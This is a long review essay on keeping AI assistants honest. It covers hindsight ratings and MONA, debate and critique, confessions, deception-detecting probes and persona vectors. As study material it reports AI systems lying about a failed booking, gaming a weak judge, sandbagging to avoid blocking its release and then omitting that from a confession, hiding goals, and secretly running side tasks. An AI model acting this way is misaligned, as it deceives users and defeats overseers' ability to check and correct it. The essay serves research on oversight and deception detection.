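MONA doesn't help with the original hotel lie. The false report and the thumbs-up belong to the same step, so lying still gets more reward than honesty. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in single replies. Using the control incentives defined by Everitt and colleagues, they also prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to control the current reward and the overseer's approval. The lie should lose approval if the overseer can see the booking error, but it may gain approval if the overseer sees only the assistant's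 message. MONA therefore depends on other ways of helping overseers, such as debate between models. It also depends on what counts as a step, so if a developer treats a forty-message conversation as one step, MONA does nothing about plans within it.

MONA conflicts with hindsight ratings because approval must be based on the overseer's prediction, not on what actually happened. When the researchers instead based approval on a frozen model's loan decisions, the hidden signals about nationality came back, because the summary could steer those decisions. Farquhar and colleagues criticise RLHS for this reason. They would rather keep predictions and use better supervision to address single-step deception.

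In the booking example, waiting until after the weekend to collect the rating removed the incentive to lie and also made talking travellers out of the trip worth 0.84. Under MONA the later rating wouldn't count, but an overseer would have to recognise a lie when the assistant told it. For an ordinary assistant today, hindsight seems more useful wherever the facts come out quickly, because many of the documented failures happen within a single reply. MONA becomes more attractive as training covers longer tasks.

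MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct most misbehaviour without it. They designed it for more capable systems.

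The experiments with RLHS and MONA used language models from 2023 and 2024. The 2022 papers on path-specific objectives and preference shifts used only simple simulations with no language model, so their results are weak evidence of how either method would work in a chatbot.

### Whose preferences count?

Scoring the weekend by the traveller's original wish gave the right answer in the booking example, but original wishes don't always deserve priority. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant can't respect both her earlier wish and her present one.

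The paper's model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. A Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The paper adds θ, the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, will lead to a new world state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the reward for the same event can change with the person's cognitive state. For example, a weekend at home is worth 0.1 to the traveller before the conversation and 0.6 after it.

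If some policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, there is no problem. Otherwise the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which θ's scores to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. In one of their test cases, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one.

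| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that moment | Rewards converting Bob if the system looks far enough ahead |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Rewards converting Bob even if the system looks only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Entrenches old preferences and pushes Derek into poetry |
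| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Still pushes Derek into poetry and ignores improvements that the AI makes possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, counting only the current step | Rewards clickbait and rules out useful long-term plans |
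| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

Final reward most closely matches rating after the weekend. Carroll and colleagues call it a carte blanche for influence because it ignores earlier preferences. Their objection also seems to apply to hindsight ratings from real users, although they don't discuss RLHS.

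Initial reward, which scores a system by the person's initial preferences, made honesty the better choice in the booking example because changing the person no longer changes the scoring. But the system can still influence the person's later preferences, even though the scoring ignores them. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still believes in some unhealthy ways of thinking. It will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, since the chatbot may have kept his views in place by then. In Derek's case, his initial preferences give poetry the highest score, so the system pushes him into it. His preferences then change so that he loses 10 points at every step.

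ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") is the paper's own attempt to avoid taking sides. A policy π qualifies only if every version θ of the person would rate it at least as highly as π_noop, the policy of having the AI do nothing. Formally, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, where EU is the expected total reward. From the policies that qualify, the designers choose one that they can't make better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories.

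It also prevents the AI from helping Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her phone on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her. If the trainer nudges her into exercising, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her again in future. Many people would approve of the nudge. But Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so any rule based only on that structure must either prevent the AI from nudging Diana or also allow it to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

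Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant from real people. They suggest letting people say directly which changes in themselves they would welcome. Diana might ask in the morning to be pushed in the evening, whereas Bob would refuse in advance. That would separate their cases, but it wouldn't settle Alice's, since she gave such an instruction and then withdrew it.

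The model also does not always distinguish persuasion from manipulation. An assistant might talk a traveller out of a trip by citing a real storm forecast or an invented one, and the traveller might be equally content at home either way. The eight objectives can tell these cases apart only if some version of the traveller gives being deceived a lower score, which may not happen if the traveller never finds out.

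Separating beliefs from preferences would help. The designers could keep the traveller's original wishes but ask what someone with those wishes would choose if they knew the truth. The assistant would then get credit for warning of a real storm, because that person might well stay at home, but not for inventing one, because they would still want to go. Carroll and colleagues discuss this option but consider it very hard to separate beliefs from preferences in practice. Current methods infer what people want from their choices and ratings, and a customer who clicks on a misleading headline looks much like one who wanted to read the article. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easy enough for a hotel reservation but much harder for politics or a marriage.

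## Can supervisors be helped to notice when they are being misled?

Most of the changed rewards still depend on someone who can recognise a falsehood, and scalable oversight is meant to help supervisors do that. Some methods use a second model to look for what is wrong with an answer, while in others developers try to get the truth from the model that gave the answer.

### Two models and a judge

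Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to argue against each other in front of a person. The simplest version works like this:

1. Two debaters see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. Training rewards each debater for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

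In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, with Alice suggesting Alaska and Bob suggesting Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to understand the passport problem when Alice raises it, without having to think of it independently.

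The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. If it is, debaters do best by being honest. The debates are needed only during training, and afterwards the model can answer the question directly.

In theory, debate can settle questions that are far too big for the judge to work through alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Alice also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts must be wrong too. Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong one, and they split that half again. After about 20 splits, only one number is left in the range, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and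 colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

In their first, much more modest experiment, an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it by revealing pixels.

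In the hotel case, a second model that could see the booking error would win the debate by quoting it. The quotation would have to be genuine, because debate can't work if debaters can make up evidence.

### When people judge the debates

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not, and a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. The team compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge questions it.

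| Judges | Accuracy without help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore help even more. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

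The judges' main disadvantage in this experiment was that they hadn't read the story, and a debater could make up for that by quoting the right passage. A supervisor who has all the evidence but can't follow it has a different problem. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that without the quotation tool a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct.

In a newer trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known science and technology. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words and no hidden text to quote from, so judges had less evidence to rely on. The team recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

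Debate raised the share of people who chose the true claim from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain. The debate result is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve from a lower starting point. Another group, who read the debates and then answered a question about a related claim, were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

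People's confidence helped indicate whether they were right. Of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were correct, but only 28% of all judgements were that confident. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

Companies can't pay people to judge every debate in training. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human verdict, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. But Carro and colleagues found that models often make poor judges. After reading debates, without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

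### Arguments too tangled to refute

The debate about counting primes works because Bob can tell which half of Alice's answer is wrong, but in some debates he can't. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. To find out which one, he would have to find a factor, and no known method is fast enough, so he can only guess. If he guesses wrong, Alice looks honest.

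Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also occurs outside mathematics. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Barnes and Christiano described it in 2020, when debaters on the wrong side built long chains of argument that their honest opponents could not rebut simply.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They break up that claim the same way, and at the end a person judges one small piece. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she was right about the direction.

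Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the strategy within that claim, he is off by about 0.01. She gains almost nothing, while Bob's estimates together imply that one of the ten claims is false, which is enough to defeat her conclusion.

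Bob can also defeat a true argument by doubting many of its parts, so the method works only for arguments whose conclusions aren't overturned by small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how sensitive an argument is to such doubts with a number ρ. If each supporting claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong. When two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, since a fair number of the studies could turn out to be wrong without changing the majority. A proof that fails if any one of its ten steps fails has ρ = 10.

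The main theorem shows that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels into which she breaks the argument. It also shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can hold her average score to about P/ρᵈ⁺¹, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. Apart from a small error term, she can raise that ceiling only by being right more often. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this, but the gap is manageable as long as each argument has few parts.

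If no stable argument exists, Alice loses even when she is right. That is the safer mistake for a supervisor, but the guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks quickly. With three levels, it is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the ten-step proof, while the largest rewards are around 1. Such small rewards might be hard to train on. The result is also proved only for idealised debaters. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which three of the researchers who wrote the paper found and corrected.

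### Does debate just reward persuasion?

A debater wins by convincing the judge, so debate might just produce better persuaders. Khan and colleagues tested this by having each debater write up to 16 versions of an argument and keep the one that another model found most convincing. This helped debaters on the right side more than those on the wrong side, so the judges, who were language models in this test, became more accurate. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is good evidence that having an opponent can make debaters' persuasive skill useful to the judge, at least when both sides have to quote from the same story.

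Rhetoric still influences people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit, with a bonus for getting it right. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stay with the reader, without changing the facts of the case. Together, these tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic.

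Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the result overstates what ordinary jargon or padding would do. But training also keeps whatever sways the judge, so this selection is fairly realistic. A bigger limitation is that only one side used the tactics. In training, both sides would learn them, and the effects might cancel out.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and a copy of it to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was right, and neither the judge nor the training had the answer key. When the researchers trained the model without a critic, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it had learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher,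 at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and then stayed high. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%.

The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The persuasion objection did hold for the critic, though. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this, although a good criticism sometimes needs more words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them somehow. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that when models argue with people, much of their advantage comes from sheer volume.

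### One critic instead of a debate

A supervisor may not need a full debate. A critique model can instead point out flaws in an answer and leave the decision to the supervisor. Saunders et al. (2022) found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese et al. (2024) found the same for model-written code, although the critique models sometimes invented problems.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured the benefit with models as judges. One model tried to solve programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models and checked the verdicts with a program.

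In three pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with hearing only the first model's side. The judge did not become noticeably more likely to reject correct solutions. Training on ratings needs this kind of improvement because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single criticism. Rebuttals may still matter in training. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round made up for a weaker judge.

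The critic didn't help in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised its objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. This is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a general rule.

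People may fail the second condition too. The analysts who worked with a coding agent usually accepted its suggestions, and a supervisor who defers to an assistant could just as easily defer to its critic. Critics will also have to improve as the models they criticise improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise.

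### Asking the model to confess

A critic has to find a flaw in another model's work, but the model that did the work may already have the relevant information. In the hotel case, the assistant had received the error message before it reported success. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report this kind of information.

After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a "confession", which lists the instructions and standards the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and mentions any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. An assistant that got a thumbs-up for the false booking report would keep that reward and earn another by admitting that the booking had failed.

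*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why a model that fools the judge scoring its task wouldn't also fool the judge scoring its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. In the confession, a lie might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest admission is easy to prove because the model can point to the trick. If the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward than lying.

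OpenAI tested confessions, in which a model reports its own failures, on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that counted badly judged the letters, and GPT-5 Thinking learned to put "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures. The same weak model scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end GPT-5 Thinking admitted nearly all of its failures.

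Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That appears to be a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the model misbehaved in half its answers, for example, it would have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

Almost all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. In one later test, on deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse with training. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these failures the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to avoid a score that would have stopped its release. They also warn that a model may answer the confession form honestly and still not mention a problem the form doesn't ask about.

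The argument for confessions is more convincing when the model admits a failure than when it denies one. An admission directs the judge to something it can check. If the model reports that nothing went wrong, the judge has to examine the whole answer again, which is the task it needed help with. Flattery poses the same problem, because a model that doesn't classify praise for a weak poem as a failure won't confess to it.

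In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and found that the models then became more likely to disclose hidden objectives when questioned. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains honest reporting into a removable add-on. Developers switch the add-on off during the model's normal work, so this training can't change the model's ordinary answers.

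### Reading the model's internal activity

Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so they don't rely on the model's own reports. Researchers train them on examples of honest and dishonest statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) examines what would have to be true for this to work. Detection would be easiest if a single internal feature were active whenever the model deceives someone, but nobody has established that models have such a feature.

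It is also hard to know when a model is lying. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to represent that as true, or it may just repeat the phrase. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. One of them treated the user as a woman, using feminine word endings when it translated her message into French, but denied having any information about her gender when she asked.

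The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest statements that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. On models that had only been told to lie, two kinds of probe had median scores of 0.85 and 0.81. On the specially trained models, they scored 0.52 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

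Cooney and colleagues also found an error in an earlier study, which had reported that probes caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary replies. After they corrected a threshold in the code, the probes caught 73.2% of lies.

Four months later, much larger probes did far better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and the most powerful one combined information from several layers of the model and many words of the text. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, even though the visible text gave no clue.

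The probes also detected AI agents that were secretly working on a second task. They ranked a harmful step above a harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that was given only the agent's actions. The difference is small, but the probes take far less compute to run.

Even a good probe would produce many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a lie, and the probe performs as well as it did on the hidden goals. Among 1,000 replies, it would catch about one lie and flag about 30 honest replies. A developer could use it to choose which conversations to examine, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying.

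Hollinsworth and colleagues also deliberately limited their probes to detecting statements that the model represents as false. The probes aren't meant to detect a misleading choice of true facts, and they may miss errors that the model doesn't represent as false. That could partly explain why Wen and colleagues' probe did so poorly on programs that misled evaluators, since a model can learn to write convincing code without representing the code as faulty.

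Most of the training transcripts are artificial, and only 5.5% of them include a model's reasoning. In the main tests, researchers had instructed or trained the models to misbehave. The probes also worked in one test where researchers had not done this, on widely used open models that give false answers about politically sensitive subjects under pressure. Nobody has yet shown that the probes work on an assistant that learned from users' ratings to mislead.

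### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What the supervisor must do | What must be true of the models | Where the evidence stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Prefer the better argument to the better style | The honest side can find the flaw and show it | Large gains for people on hidden texts, small ones on science; training tested on mathematics with a model as judge |
| Critique | Check the criticism instead of trusting it | The critic spots errors better than the supervisor | Some help for people with summaries and code; mixed results for model judges |
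| Confessions | Ask about the right failures and verify what the model admits | The model can tell that it fell short | One company's small-scale training, on tests meant to provoke failures |
| Probes | Supply correctly labelled examples and follow up alarms | Lies leave a consistent trace in the model | Mostly lies that researchers asked for or trained in |

The false hotel report is an easy case for all four. The error is in the log, a critic could quote it, the assistant could admit it, and a probe might detect that the assistant had contradicted the log. Bad advice about a marriage is harder because there is no log. In that case debate has an advantage over probes, because an opponent could supply the considerations the assistant left out. However, none of these studies tested debate on personal advice.

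The methods might also work better together. A probe could flag conversations for a critic to examine, and a supervisor who distrusts a confession that reports no deception could ask for a debate. Combining methods helps only if they fail in different cases. For example, if the critic is a copy of the assistant, it may share the assistant's mistaken belief, in which case the critic would raise no objection and the assistant would have nothing to confess.

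All of this information goes to the developer or to a person who rates answers for training. The traveller sees none of it unless the company passes it on, and a confession that the booking failed is of little use to them on Friday night if it is only in a training log.

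## Can models be trained and deployed to support a person's own judgement?

To be useful to a traveller, an assistant has to report a failed booking when it happens. If the traveller then asks what to do, the assistant should help them choose without steering them toward whichever option would earn it the best rating. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave in such cases.

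### What the companies' rules ask for

When Anthropic rewrote the document setting out Claude's principles in January 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training its model on a simple list of rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that they mostly prefer cultivating judgement to imposing rules, because a rigid rule can teach the wrong lesson. If Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

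Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to change people's minds only through legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. They accept appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Their definition of deception includes misleading people with technically true statements or selective emphasis, so it would cover promoting a conspiracy theory using only true facts. Their rule of thumb is that Claude should suspect it is manipulating people if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out.

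OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts rules by who can override them. Nobody can override "root" rules, but users and developers (here, companies that build products on the model) can tell the model to drop "user-level" defaults. OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer people in pursuit of its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts. The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default. In one of its examples, OpenAI counts it as a violation to praise a haiku without mentioning that it breaks the usual syllable pattern.

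These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no changes to the rules on agendas or sycophancy in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though both updates included small unspecified edits. The August update also clarified how assistants should handle false premises.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading users on a developer's instructions | Claude may take another name and withhold information, but may not give false information that could deceive the user | Developers can explicitly override the default against lying, though usage policies forbid some deception |
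| Giving opinions | Frank, like a knowledgeable friend, but reserved on contested politics | Usually neutral on moral and political questions, with the strongest arguments for each position |
| A user's questionable choice | Express concern, then respect it | Briefly note any conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect it |
| Dependence | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | No relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones |

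OpenAI and Anthropic's difference over what developers can ask of a model matters most for deception. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks directly, OpenAI accepts Fred replying that it isn't sure and is just a bot. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude could decline to answer the question, but claiming not to know would probably count as a lie.

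### From a document to a model's behaviour

A written rule changes a model only if developers use it in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes one way to do this. A model answers a question, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace people's ratings of which answer is less harmful. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes training models to recall the company's safety rules and reason about them before answering. A judge model that can read the rules then provides part of the reward.

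With either method, training no longer has to reward whatever earns the traveller's thumbs-up. A judge with a rule about reporting failures can mark down the false booking report if it can see the error. But if the company also trains on users' ratings, the two rewards can conflict. OpenAI believes something like this happened with the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI calls it partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely the models follow it, using 596 short prompts covering all the text-only parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

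| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better, but this is weak evidence that the written rules caused the improvement. Guo and Wolfe expected some increase anyway, because OpenAI had changed the rules since it trained the older models. The model that did the grading also got the highest score, although people checked the grading guidelines on sample answers. The prompts are simple everyday requests, and the published results don't include a separate score for sycophancy, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 flatters people less than GPT-4o did.

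Anthropic's work on blackmail provides better evidence about cause. Example answers that explained the values behind a choice reduced harmful behaviour much more than examples of good behaviour alone. This supports Askell and Carlsmith's preference for explaining rules, but a model that has learned not to blackmail people may still flatter them, for example by praising a bad poem.

### Finding sycophancy inside the model

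Developers can also look for sycophancy in a model's internal activity. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, did this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method needs only a description of the trait:

1. Another language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as always agreeing with the user and never flattering them, along with questions likely to bring out the trait.
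2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model checks which answers are sycophantic.
3. The researchers average the model's internal activity over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The persona vector is v = mean(a | sycophantic) − mean(a | not sycophantic), where a is the activity in one layer of the model, represented as a long list of numbers. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity makes its answers more flattering, and subtracting it makes them less so. Kirk and colleagues used a similar kind of vector to make chatbots warmer or colder.

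The vector can also be used to measure how training changes a model. Chen and colleagues trained the models on various sets of examples, some sycophantic and others merely full of mistakes. Models whose activity shifted more along the vector for a trait during training showed more of that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

Developers can use this to screen data before training. For each example, they measure how far the answer lies along v and compare it with the model's own answer to the same prompt. If the example scores 6 and the model's own answer scores 2 (invented numbers), training on that example would probably push the model toward sycophancy. In a large collection of real chats, the method picked out examples that a language-model filter had missed, including some romantic role-play. This is useful because a filter may not flag such chats as a problem.

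If the data can't be cleaned, developers can subtract the sycophancy vector v whenever the model is in use. This reduced sycophancy, but subtracting a large amount also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that it worked better to add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, a method they compare to a vaccine. It also did less damage to the models' general abilities. Training changes a model's weights only as much as it must to reproduce the examples, so if the added vector already makes the answers flattering, the weights need to change less.

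The method requires developers to know which trait they are worried about. A false booking report contains no flattery, so a vector for sycophancy might miss it, though the team also built one for making things up. The experiments used fixed example answers instead of users' ratings, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a model that learns for itself, over repeated rounds, which users reward encouragement.

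### More faithful drafts that fewer writers wanted

Even if developers can remove an unwanted behaviour, users may prefer the model that has it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to each write paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the participant's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

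Another 10,017 people gave about 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs without knowing who or what had written each one. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. Writers liked the idea of seeming clearer, but most didn't want to seem more extreme.

The researchers first tried warning a new group of 669 writers with pop-up messages, some of which said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. The team then added a 113-word instruction to the AI's prompt, telling it to preserve the writer's position. The AI added 7.4 points of extremity without the instruction and 6.2 with it, a difference that chance could explain. Costello and colleagues had more success with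 an instruction to be accurate, so written instructions evidently work for some problems and not for others.

A third remedy, choosing among several AI drafts, worked. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings to train two reward models, one to predict how extreme readers would find an AI draft and the other how extreme they would find the writer's own text. The system then chose the draft whose predicted score was closest to the writer's. For example, if the writer's own text was predicted to score 65 out of 100 in favour of a proposal, the system would choose a draft at 66 over one at 80. The researchers did not train the writing models any further.

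This cut the extra extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version to their own also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. This is probably because readers tend to find confident, clear writing more extreme, so the chosen drafts also lost some of the confidence and clarity that writers wanted. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build more faithful assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

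The writers may have chosen reasonably, since someone might accept sounding a little more extreme in order to sound much clearer. The study also measured distortion against what people had written, so if someone with firm views wrote hesitantly, the bolder version could be closer to what they think. But the warnings were general, and more writers might have changed their minds if they had been told that a particular paragraph would make them sound more extreme.

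The use of AI also affected readers. In a game with real money, readers entrusted writers who had used AI with more of a 20-pence stake: 0.6 pence more when the AI had changed readers' impressions little, and 2.5 pence more when it had changed them a lot. The more distorted paragraphs were also more persuasive than those people wrote themselves, while the less distorted ones had no clear advantage. A reward based on the writer's approval doesn't account for readers trusting someone more than they otherwise would.

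### Warnings, questions and both sides of the case

More specific warnings have worked better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, the interface labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the manipulative wording, and explained the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those of participants who saw no warnings.

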